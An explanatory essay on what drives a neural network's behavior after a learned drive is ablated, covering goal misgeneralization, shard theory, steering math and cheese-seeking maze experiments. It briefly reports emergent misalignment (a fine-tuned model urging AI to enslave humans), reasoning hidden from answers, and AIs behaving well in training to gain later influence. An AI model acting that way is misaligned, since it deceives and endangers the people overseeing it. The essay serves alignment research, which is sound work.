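# What governs an AI model's behavior after one of its learned drives is removed

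## Learned drives and what it means to remove one

A learned drive is a part of a trained neural network's computation that pushes the network's actions toward a particular kind of outcome. The term doesn't imply feeling or awareness. One network can have several learned drives. Researchers can find some of them and delete them while the network runs, but it is not obvious what controls the network's behavior afterwards. The network might default to some neutral behavior, another drive might control its actions, or its behavior might stop making sense.

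*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated mouse trained in mazes by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program receives a numerical reward for some outcomes and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the upper-right corner of every training maze. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore earned the same reward, so the mouse may have learned to seek the cheese, the corner, or both. If someone then removed the drive to seek cheese, the mouse might stand still, walk to the corner, or run into walls.

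How much deleting a bad objective improves safety depends on what governs the network's behavior afterward. If the network settles into harmless behavior, finding and deleting the objective is enough. If the next strongest drive takes over, a good objective must already be in place and strong enough to be the one that takes over. Otherwise the deletion replaces a known bad objective with one that nobody has examined.

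### How training leaves drives that nobody specified

Developers design the process that trains a network, but they do not design what the network learns and almost never understand it, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out. Training selects for whatever earns reward on the training examples, and often more than one objective would earn it.

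Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the developers used in training, from the behavioral objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimize. In their best-known example, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

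This can happen only under two conditions. The training must be varied enough to teach real skills, since otherwise the agent only memorizes sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy, another objective that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or rewards the agent more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but left them caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

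Here the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a separate term, goal misspecification, for cases where the objective that developers or users supply poorly represents what they want. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning to any kind of training, and added the requirement that the model be able to carry out the intended goal in the new situation. An agent that cannot reach the coin has a problem of ability, whatever its goals. The same distinction between goals and abilities applies after a drive is removed.

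Some drives are active only in certain situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based a theory of human values on what they called shards, which are influences formed by reward and activated by particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives a short account. The word "shard" now also refers to learned drives of this kind in networks.

### Activations, directions and the act of removal

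A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every possible action or next word, and the network converts these scores into probabilities. The activations change with every input, but the network's weights are set by training and stay fixed while it runs.

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta with public weights, produces a list of 8,192 activations for each piece of text at each layer. Such a list is a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept or trait varies. Researchers usually find one by subtracting one average from another. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, looked for the direction behind this model's habit of often replying to a request with a clarifying question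 when it could have answered. The direction was the average of the activations just before the clarifying questions minus the average just before all other replies, scaled to length one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotions in a similar way. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

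With a direction v in hand, a researcher can intervene in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations h during a run:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative α weakens it. Neither changes the model's weights. The effect of a given α depends on how large the activations usually are, so Sofroniew and colleagues state their steering strengths relative to the average size of the activations at that layer.

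Removal, or ablation, means deleting or neutralizing an internal signal while the network runs. For a direction of length one, the formula is

h ← h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far the activations extend along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removal leaves (0, 4). Steering with α = −5 overshoots to (−2, 4), which gives the network a signal of the opposite sign. If a researcher steers hard against a drive and sees new behavior, that opposite signal may be the cause, rather than the absence of the drive. After removal, later layers can add the signal back, so Jalal-Kamali applied the formula at all 80 layers of the model.

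Any edit to the activations disturbs the network somewhat, and the disturbance alone might change what it does. To check for this, researchers use a random-direction control, in which they make the same intervention along a random direction and compare the results. In one of Jalal-Kamali's control runs, removing a random direction altered the wording of 42 out of 50 replies but had almost no effect on the habit being studied, as the number of clarifying questions only went from 21 to 19. Without such a comparison, a claim that behavior changed because one particular drive was removed is weak.

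Researchers can also remove a drive by further training, or fine-tuning, which changes the weights. When they instead remove a drive during a run, it returns once they switch the intervention off. That intervention adds nothing to the weights, so whatever then governs the model's behavior must draw on what the network had already learned. Fine-tuning can build something new while it weakens the old drive, and the training examples may themselves teach a replacement. Good behavior after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence about what lay underneath the old drive.

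### Personas, emergent misalignment and model organisms

A language model's behavior may be governed by something more like a persona than a single objective. A persona is a character, with its typical traits, that a model can speak and act as. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how models acquire personas. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which requires it to simulate the people and characters in them. Post-training then refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything in the model has aims of its own beyond the Assistant's.

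Personas have directions too. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Researchers can steer along such a direction or remove it, as they can with the direction for a narrower habit.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that a model acquires from training on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave violent advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the harm is diffuse and serves no identifiable goal. *Overtrained,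 Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models.

Models with this fault are useful to researchers as model organisms, a term from biology that in AI research means models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can study it. They suit removal experiments because the original model is still available for comparison. Researchers can take the difference between the two models as a direction, remove it, and see whether the original behavior returns. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cautions that such experiments act on a model that is already misaligned, so the claim that the same direction mattered before the harmful training remains an inference until somebody measures it in the original. A fault from a short, deliberate training run may also be easier to remove than one that developed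 along with the rest of the network.

### The drive, its trigger and its expression

If a behavior stops after a researcher deletes a signal, the drive may be gone, but two other explanations also fit the observation.

The deleted signal may have been the perception that triggers the drive. A mouse that cannot perceive cheese will not go to it, even if its drive to seek cheese is intact. This may apply to the maze network, since Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that their main way of weakening its cheese-seeking often amounts to stopping it from perceiving cheese at that location. If the network cannot perceive the cheese, it should act as it does in a maze without any. But if it still perceives the cheese and has lost only the drive to seek it, it is in a state that training may never have produced, and its behavior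 in mazes without cheese might not predict what it will do.

The deleted signal may instead have been the drive's expression, the last step from drive to visible behavior. Jalal-Kamali's study includes a case of this caused by an instruction rather than a deletion. DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its written reasoning, received requests with a mild ethical problem and an instruction to leave ethical considerations out. In 83 of 100 cases, the concern appeared in the reasoning and was then set aside. Someone reading only the answers would have seen no sign of it. If a removal works this way, it is a mistake to look for what replaced the drive, because the drive is still active inside the network and may affect behavior by another route.

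Some checks help tell the three apart, though few experiments include them all. If other parts of the network still encode where the cheese is, the trigger has survived. If a different cue for the same goal brings the behavior back, the drive has survived and the researcher removed only one of several triggers. If the drive still shows in the model's written reasoning, or in an action the researcher did not think to block, only its expression has been removed.

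### Three candidate answers and two further outcomes

Whatever governs behavior after a removal is the successor. The simple question allows three candidates for it.

The first is a neutral default, in which the network keeps its abilities but no longer favors one outcome over another. A maze agent in this condition would still move through corridors without trouble, but it would either stop or choose among nearby objects at roughly chance rates. For a language model, the evidence would be fluent, relevant answers with no lean in any direction. This is hard to establish because a chat model's ordinary helpful manner is itself a product of training. A model that becomes a polite assistant after a removal may not be in a neutral state, because its behavior may come from a benign Assistant persona that it learned in training.

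The second candidate is the next strongest drive. It already influenced the intact network, and it would govern behavior at its original strength once the stronger drive was removed. The behavior should be competent and consistent, and a researcher should be able to predict it from the network before the removal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, supply a way to measure this, although they did not remove any drives. They put maze agents in front of two objects at a time, ran 100 episodes for each pair, and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often 200 steps went by without it reaching either. They then gave each object a score such that

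P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

As an invented example, suppose an agent scores a red cross 3, a blue ring 2 and a black plus sign 0. It then picks the ring over the plus sign 88% of the time. If we remove the drive toward the cross and the next strongest drive takes over, the agent should go for the ring and still pick it over the plus sign about 88% of the time.

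The third candidate is incoherence, in which nothing organizes the behavior any more and the agent's abilities degrade. The agent gets stuck or walks into walls, or its choices run in a circle (cross over ring, ring over plus, plus over cross), so that no set of scores fits them. In a language model, the text loses its grammar or its topic. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had another model grade each steered answer separately for how strongly it showed the target trait, for coherence and for relevance. Separate grades are necessary because gibberish also scores low on the trait, so a researcher who measured only the trait would count gibberish as a success.

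Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal test of whether behavior has a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent took. One averages over agents that each pursue some reward R, weighted by how plausible that reward was beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over all R

The other explanation averages in the same way over devices, which are policies that optimize nothing. If the first explanation gives the observed paths a higher average probability than the second, the behavior counts as goal-directed, and the same calculation shows which rewards explain it best. After a removal, goal-directed behavior with a new reward points to another drive. Behavior that devices explain better fits both a neutral default and incoherence, as does an episode that runs out of time before the agent reaches any object. Only a check on the agent's remaining abilities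 can distinguish a neutral default from incoherence.

The three candidates all assume that the removed drive stays removed and that the other drives stay as they were. Either half of this assumption can fail, which adds two possible outcomes. The first is return, in which the effect of the removed drive comes back. Other parts of the network may restore it in the same run, a language model may reach the same action through its written reasoning, or later training may rebuild it. A return within a run can be recognized when the old behavior reappears while the original signal stays at zero.

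The other is release. Some drives and representations act mainly to restrain another drive, and removing the restraint makes that drive stronger than it was in the intact network. Release can look just like a takeover by the next strongest drive, since a different drive ends up in control in both cases, but in a takeover that drive's strength doesn't change. In the invented example, release would move the agent's preference for the ring over the plus sign away from 88%, and scores from the intact network would no longer predict what the agent does.

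## How several drives combine into one action

A network with several learned drives produces one action at a time, so it must combine their influences into a single choice. The effect of removing a drive depends largely on how the network combines them. Removing one leaves the others unchanged if the network simply adds their influences together, but changes them if one drive suppresses another or a single search produces them all.

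### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner set out in 2022, claims that reward shapes a system's values without being what the system values. Pope compared reward to a chisel in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP. CHAI gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward center, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After enough such episodes, the person has a lasting drive to seek the friend's company, which is active only in some situations.

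The equivalent in a network can be very simple. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a more recent account of how training selects drives, describes a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab when its trash detector is active near the center of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. The network doesn't need to represent a clean floor or the reward itself. The trigger can also be internal, as in Pope's example of a shard that activates when a person's thoughts turn rude and pushes the next thoughts away from rudeness, without any outward sign.

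Shard theorists are much less definite about how shards combine. *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), a critical summary by LawrenceC, explains that shards influence a planner rather than voting on actions directly. They do this in whatever ways led to their favored plans in the past. A baby's juice shard might bring up a memory of drinking juice, because that memory has led to plans that ended in juice. But LawrenceC found no claim about how much weight each shard has, or how the shards' "bids" turn into an action.

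*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, written independently of that summary, has a more specific rule. Each active shard works largely without interference from the others and gives high log-probabilities to the actions it favors. The last layer adds these up and converts the totals into probabilities:

score(a) = d₁(a) + d₂(a) + … + dₙ(a)

P(a) = exp(score(a)) / Σ exp(score(b)), summed over all actions b

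Here d₁(a) is the amount one drive adds to the score of action a in the present situation. It is negative if the drive counts against the action and zero if the drive is inactive. Under this additive model, removing a drive deletes its term, and the remaining drives determine the action with the same strengths as before.

The effect of deleting a drive is harder to predict when a planner sits between the drives and the action. Deleting the juice shard would also stop it from bringing up memories, which would change any other drive that responded to them.

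### One search toward one objective

The main alternative is what LawrenceC calls the rational agent model. In this model, the agent has a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how much the agent prefers it, and the agent looks for the plan whose outcome has the highest number. Its apparent drives are then different ways of pursuing the same objective.

On this view, the effect of a removal depends on which part the researcher deletes. An agent might collect keys only because keys open the exit. If a researcher deletes its tendency to collect keys, the agent should use another way out if there is one. If there isn't, its search should lead it back to collecting keys. No other drive takes over in either case. If the researcher instead deletes whatever marks the exit as the objective, the search has nothing left to rank plans by. The agent could still find its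 way around, but it would have no next-strongest drive to act on.

*The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect heavily trained systems to have a single objective. An AI with many narrow drives does badly in a new training environment where none of them fits. If it also has a general motivation, such as seeking reward, that motivation will favor the right action there, and training will strengthen it each time. One goal may also take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. But narrow drives are faster to run, and developers might use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a separate motivation for each would earn just as much reward.

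LawrenceC similarly argues that training on more tasks should weed out agents that pursue an imperfect stand-in for reward, because fewer stand-ins match reward on every task. A commenter on the summary replied that training can only select among behaviors the agent tries. Suppose a sequence of 300 precise actions in StarCraft triggered a glitch worth a million points. AlphaStar, an agent trained on that game, would never find the sequence, so training would never favor a version that exploited it.

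Pope argues against the single objective by pointing out that people hide Oreos from themselves. Someone with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for being fit would weigh the two and have no reason to hide anything. Hiding them makes sense if the desire for an Oreo is active only when one is in sight and a more abstract preference governs the rest of the time. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, answered that he is a vegan and turns down meat with the menu in front of him. Pope granted that this happens but thought it unusual. I think Filan's case matters more than that reply allows.

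 A principle that is active everywhere works much like a single objective, and deleting it would change behavior everywhere.

Pope also points out that almost anything can count as maximizing something. Researchers can replace a network with an optimizer that has an explicit objective and gives identical outputs, but they learn no more about the network's preferences from that objective than from its weights. They therefore can't use a "single objective" in this sense to predict what happens when a drive is removed. The single-objective view is testable only if the objective is a distinct part of the network that a researcher could find and delete.

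### Drives that merge

Drives might also start out separate and merge as a system becomes more capable. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes this process as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, an AI that values emotional connections with people and also values appearing trustworthy might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over people. Ngo's human example is someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and then lies whenever lying is useful.

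If two drives have merged in this way, deleting one of the old narrow behaviors should have little lasting effect, because the broad value will produce that behavior again wherever it is useful. Deleting the broad value should remove several behaviors at once. A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that the narrow values disappear at all, arguing that an agent that cares about three things has no reason to switch to a fourth that happens to generate them. At most, the agent would use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. In that case, deleting the broad value would leave the narrow ones to guide behavior again. Ngo replied that narrow values often conflict or fail to cover a case, and that resolving these problems changes the values, much as Darwin changed what people meant by an organism being well fitted to its environment. A removal experiment could in principle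 decide between these two positions.

Merging also affects whether another drive remains to take over after one is removed. The same commenter suggested that an agent would drop a value that the others always outweigh, since computing it is wasted computation. LawrenceC describes how a drive could instead lose influence while staying intact. The drives with the most general goals steer the agent away from situations that would reinforce the others, so only the general drives' scores grow. If a general drive's score climbs from 2 to 8 while a narrow drive's stays at 2, the chance that the agent follows the narrow drive falls from 50% to about 0.25%. An observer could barely distinguish this from the narrow drive having vanished. But if a researcher deletes the general drive, the narrow drive is still there at its full strength of 2, whereas a drive the agent had dropped would be gone.

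### Objections to shard theory

Critics, including LawrenceC, complain that nobody has defined a shard precisely. LawrenceC also found no procedure for finding the shards in a given network, and was unsure how to identify one even by introspection. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that the working definition, roughly a set of computations that were useful for reaching reward in the past, leaves out some habits that influence behavior. Training often strengthens a useless action that happened to come just before a reward, and the resulting habit isn't a shard because it was never useful. The term therefore labels some of a network's computations without ruling anything out. This is a practical problem for predicting what takes over after a drive is removed, since a leftover habit might do so just as well as a shard.

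One reply is that the concept mainly directs attention to what training strengthens. Turner has conceded, according to the same essay, that calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake. *The behavioral selection model* avoids the difficulty by treating motivations only as a description of how an AI's inputs lead to its outputs, without claiming that anything inside the AI corresponds to them. That is reasonable for forecasting behavior, but it doesn't help someone who wants to delete a drive, because a deletion has to act on some mechanism. LawrenceC proposed looking for shards inside small agents like those of Langosco and colleagues, and the maze experiments in the next section do something similar.

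Critics also doubt that shards bargain with each other. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a proposed "values handshake" late in training, in which shards that can model each other agree to divide up the future according to each one's chances in an open conflict. From then on, the AI acts on one utility function. The essay neither accepts nor rejects this proposal, but says it goes far beyond the existing formal work and evidence. Pope once expected shards to make every trade that would benefit them, but said on AXRP that he no longer does because this would take too much computation. Each shard is active only in some situations, so a fair deal would require predicting every situation the agent will meet, and the number of possible inputs is probably exponentially large.

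Ngo worries that a deal between shards might leave some with almost no power, so a good drive early in training guarantees little about later behavior. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion from March 2026, one participant judged that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but expected more intelligent and reflective systems to become maximizers by default. The additive model, which requires no bargaining, is a reasonable starting point for experiments that remove a drive from current networks.

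### A worked example

An agent at a junction might have a cherry to its left, a pear straight ahead and a plum to its right. A separate drive pulls it toward each fruit, and the three paths have scores of 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. Dividing each by that sum gives the probability that the agent chooses each fruit, which is 0.665 for the cherry, 0.245 for the pear and 0.090 for the plum.

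Removing the cherry drive lowers the cherry's score from 3 to 0, which changes the probabilities to 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. The pear drive, previously the second strongest, now has the most influence on what the agent does. The agent still goes left 9% of the time because a score of zero makes an action less likely without ruling it out.

The odds of pear against plum are the same before and after, at about 2.7 to 1. When we divide one probability by the other, the sum in the denominator cancels:

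P(pear) / P(plum) = exp(score of pear − score of plum) = exp(2 − 1) ≈ 2.7

The cherry's score doesn't appear in this expression, so a removal that affects only that score cannot change the odds. The same property kept the ring's 88% fixed in the earlier example. To test for plain handover, we can therefore check whether the odds among the remaining actions stay the same after a removal.

Applying the test to observed choices takes a lot of data. In 100 trials with the intact agent, we would expect about 24 pears and 9 plums. With counts that small, chance alone could put the measured odds anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.8. A researcher who can read the scores directly from the network avoids this problem.

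### When one drive holds back another

Now suppose the pear drive has a strength of 4, and the cherry drive cuts it to 2 whenever both are active. The intact agent's scores are still 3, 2 and 1, and it behaves exactly as before. But removing the cherry drive now raises the pear's score to 4 as well as lowering the cherry's to 0.

| Case | Cherry | Pear | Plum | Odds of pear to plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
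| Intact agent, with or without restraint | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.7 |
| Cherry drive removed, no restraint | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 2.7 |
| Cherry drive removed, pear drive released | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 20.1 |

The pear drive takes over in both cases, but after a release it dominates far more than the agent's earlier behavior at that junction would suggest. Behavior before a removal does not determine behavior after it, because the intact agent's behavior shows only the total scores, and many combinations of drives give the same totals.

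The same problem arises for whole motivations. *The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of AI that could earn equally high reward in training. The first seeks reward or something close to it. The second has a long-term goal and behaves well to gain influence later. The third has a patchwork of narrow drives that happen to cover the training tasks. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that all these motivations lead to the same behavior. Deleting the representation of reward would affect each AI differently. The reward-seeker would lose its whole objective, while the AI with a long-term goal would keep that goal but lose a means of reaching it. The AI with narrow drives might lose one of them or none.

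Ordinary training can produce drives that inhibit each other. In *Neural Networks with Motivation* (2019), Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, to predict rewards and punishments from cues. An extra input indicated whether the current block of trials had rewards or punishments. The network developed two large groups of cells, one responding to rewards and the other to punishments. Cells tended to excite others in their own group and inhibit those in the opposite group. Silencing one group should therefore reduce inhibition of the other, but Shuvaev and colleagues did not test this, and their network predicted outcomes rather than choosing actions.

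Changed odds don't prove that one drive was suppressing another. The cherry drive might instead add 3 to the cherry and subtract 2 from the path ahead, where the pear is, while the pear drive adds its full 4. The totals are again 3, 2 and 1, and the removal has the same result. We can tell the two explanations apart by taking the pear away, which leaves the pear drive inactive. If the cherry drive subtracts from the path ahead regardless, the intact agent should now go straight on only 0.6% of the time. The figure should be about 4% if the cherry drive works by suppressing the pear drive, since there would be nothing to suppress.

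If the cherry is removed, the cherry drive should be inactive, and the intact agent's choices between pear and plum would also show the pear drive's real strength before any drive is deleted. This test works only if deleting the cherry drive leaves the network in the same state as removing the cherry does, which is not guaranteed.

### When only the strongest drive counts

Some selection mechanisms pick one winner instead of adding scores. A commenter on LawrenceC's summary describes a model of the mind that works this way, with parts sending competing bids. With drive strengths of 3, 2 and 1, such an agent always goes for the cherry, and once the cherry drive is removed, it always goes for the pear.

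The handover is completely clean, but nobody could have predicted it by watching the intact agent at that junction. The agent never chose the pear or the plum there, so its choices didn't show which drive came next, and the odds test has nothing to compare. To predict the handover, a researcher would have to look at situations where the cherry drive is inactive, or find the losing bids inside the network.

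LawrenceC sketches an intermediate model in which the agent picks one drive by lottery and acts on it alone. Each drive's chance of being picked is calculated from its score with the usual formula, so the intact agent again chooses the pear with probability 0.665, the plum with 0.245 and the cherry with 0.090. If the removal takes the cherry drive out of the lottery, the probabilities become 0.731 for the pear, 0.269 for the plum and zero for the cherry. The odds of pear to plum stay at 2.7, so this agent also passes the test. It differs from the additive model, in which the cherry still gets 9% of choices after the removal.

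Adding the drives' scores also allows compromises, which picking a single winning drive does not. If one drive gives north, northeast and east scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3, 4 and 3. The agent then goes northeast 58% of the time, although neither drive scores northeast highest. If the drive toward the north is removed, the agent goes east 71% of the time, up from 21%. This fits the remaining drive, but a researcher who ranked the intact agent's actions by how often it took them would not have expected such a large increase.

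### Strongest in the present situation

A drive's contribution depends on the situation, so the "next strongest drive" can differ from one situation to another. *The behavioral selection model* calls a drive influential if it changes the probabilities of actions substantially and across many contexts. That is a sensible measure of overall importance but a poor guide to which drive takes over in a particular situation. If the pear drive adds 5 in one situation out of ten and the plum drive adds 1 in all of them, their averages are 0.5 and 1. The plum drive ranks higher overall, but the pear drive outweighs it 5 to 1 in the situation where both are active.

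The ranking of drives can also change from moment to moment. In another experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid of four rooms, each with its own resource, such as food or water. The agent's network received its position and four motivation levels, one for each resource. Each level rose by 1 per step, up to a cap, and dropped to zero when the agent entered the matching room. With a high cap, the best strategy was to cycle through the rooms, spending three steps in each. On entering a room, the agent had a motivation of 9 for that room's resource and, by the same rule, about 6 and 3 for the next two rooms. Three steps later, the order had shifted by one room. If we deleted one of these drives, which one took over would depend on when we deleted it.

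A drive can determine which situations an agent gets into. In one of LawrenceC's examples, a drive to be healthy steers a person away from the candy store, so the drive for candy never becomes active. Without the health drive, the person walks past the store and the candy drive operates at its ordinary strength. The person then eats much more candy over a day, which looks as if the health drive had been suppressing the candy drive, even though the odds of choosing candy in front of the store haven't changed. To tell whether a drive was suppressed, a researcher has to compare choices made in the same situation before and after the removal, not just the totals.

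### When no other drive is active

If only the cherry drive is active at a junction, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, and the agent goes for the cherry 91% of the time. After that drive is removed, all three scores are zero, so each path has a probability of one third. This is how a neutral default would arise in the additive model.

Real scores are rarely equal. If the remaining scores are 0.2, 0 and −0.1, the actions have probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, which are hard to distinguish from equal chances in a short experiment. But if the program always takes the top-scoring action instead of drawing one at random, a lead of 0.2 is enough for the agent to pick the same action every time, just as it did with a lead of 3. An observer might then wrongly infer a strong new drive unless they check the gap between the scores.

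The outcome also depends on which options have equal scores. A maze agent that has no preference among fruits but still scores walking into walls very low falls back on a neutral default, while an agent that gives every move the same score behaves incoherently.

Shuvaev and colleagues came close to this case when they trained 41 networks on the four-room task with every motivation input set to zero. Cycling through all the rooms was the best strategy in three quarters of the runs, and the networks had enough information to find it, but only one did. Many earned no more than a random walk would have. Since these networks never had a motivation signal, they don't show what happens to a network that learns to use one and then loses it. Still, most of them learned a rigid habit without one, going back and forth between two rooms.

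## What maze-solving agents seek once their main target is removed

Mini and colleagues made an early attempt to suppress one drive in a trained network and see what the network does without it. They took the simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese and edited its activations so that it mostly stopped going to the cheese. Instead, it went toward the top right of the maze, where the cheese had been during training. The next strongest drive seems to have taken over, but there is some doubt about whether the edit removed a drive at all.

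### The mouse and its two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the mouse. In the nth version, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right n × n squares of each training maze. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth version. The cheese could be in any free square of a 5 × 5 region, so going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward. Training could therefore strengthen two drives, one that brought the mouse to the region and one that took it from there to the cheese. In the first version the cheese was always in the corner square, and Turner found that this mouse never detours for cheese.

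The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 pixel picture of the entire maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the episode ends with a reward of 10 when it reaches the cheese. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 different mazes, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

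The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. To see how the mouse chooses there, they ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes, with the cheese allowed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 runs that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the region where it was placed during training.

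The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time, making about 38% fewer wrong guesses.

The regression used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse went for the cheese less often as any of these distances grew. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese fairly close to the corner, and in another it wouldn't go two squares for cheese near its starting point.

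The effect of straight-line distance is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls. If an agent simply wanted to reach the cheese as soon as possible, only the number of steps would matter. Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, because shard theory predicts that seeing cheese nearby would activate the drive. The evidence for the effect is moderate. Step distance and straight-line distance from the decision square have a correlation of 0.89, which makes their effects hard to tell apart, and Mini and colleagues are more confident that step distance matters.

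These statistics show that the choice depends on the maze, but they aren't evidence enough that the network has two drives. A single computation that scored each square by both its cheese and its closeness to the corner could lead to the same choices. Telling these possibilities apart requires changing part of the network.

### Where the network represents the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. By moving the cheese and inspecting the grids, they found 11 channels whose positive values moved with it. One of these, channel 55, has values around 0.6 where the cheese is and mostly small negative values elsewhere.

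They tested these channels by resampling, which meant running the network on one maze with the values in the 11 channels replaced by values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the places differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests they carry something else as well.

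A stricter comparison gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The position of the cheese mattered only for the first set, as expected. But the gap was smaller than Mini and colleagues expected, perhaps partly because averaging over all squares hides large changes at the few where the mouse has a real choice.

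The channels also work in reverse. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, far above its usual value, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. They scored each target by the probabilities of the correct actions along the route to it:

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps. Taking the t-th root keeps routes from scoring low just because they are long. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

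Putting cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they hadn't found. Deleting only the 11 channels would probably leave part of the drive in place, and any remaining cheese-seeking wouldn't show what the network would seek without that drive.

One small experiment comes closer to removal in the strict sense. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, set all of channel 55 to zero and watched how the mouse's choices changed in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less attracted to the cheese, and nothing else about its behavior changed. We would expect this result if several channels do the same job.

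### Subtracting the cheese vector

To suppress the drive more thoroughly, the team computed what they called a cheese vector. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference at the halfway layer:

c = (activations with cheese) − (activations without cheese)

They then subtracted this vector at every step of a new run, h ← h − c, wherever the mouse was. In the terms used earlier, this is steering with α = −1. The amount subtracted stays the same however strongly the network represents the cheese at that moment.

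At the starting square, subtracting c restores the activations of a maze without cheese. Elsewhere it is only an approximation. As an invented example, suppose the activations at the start are (4, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without, so that c is (3, 0). At a later square they might be (2, 5) with cheese and (0, 5) without. Subtracting c there gives (−1, 5), which overshoots. It wasn't obvious that the network would keep working with c subtracted throughout a maze.

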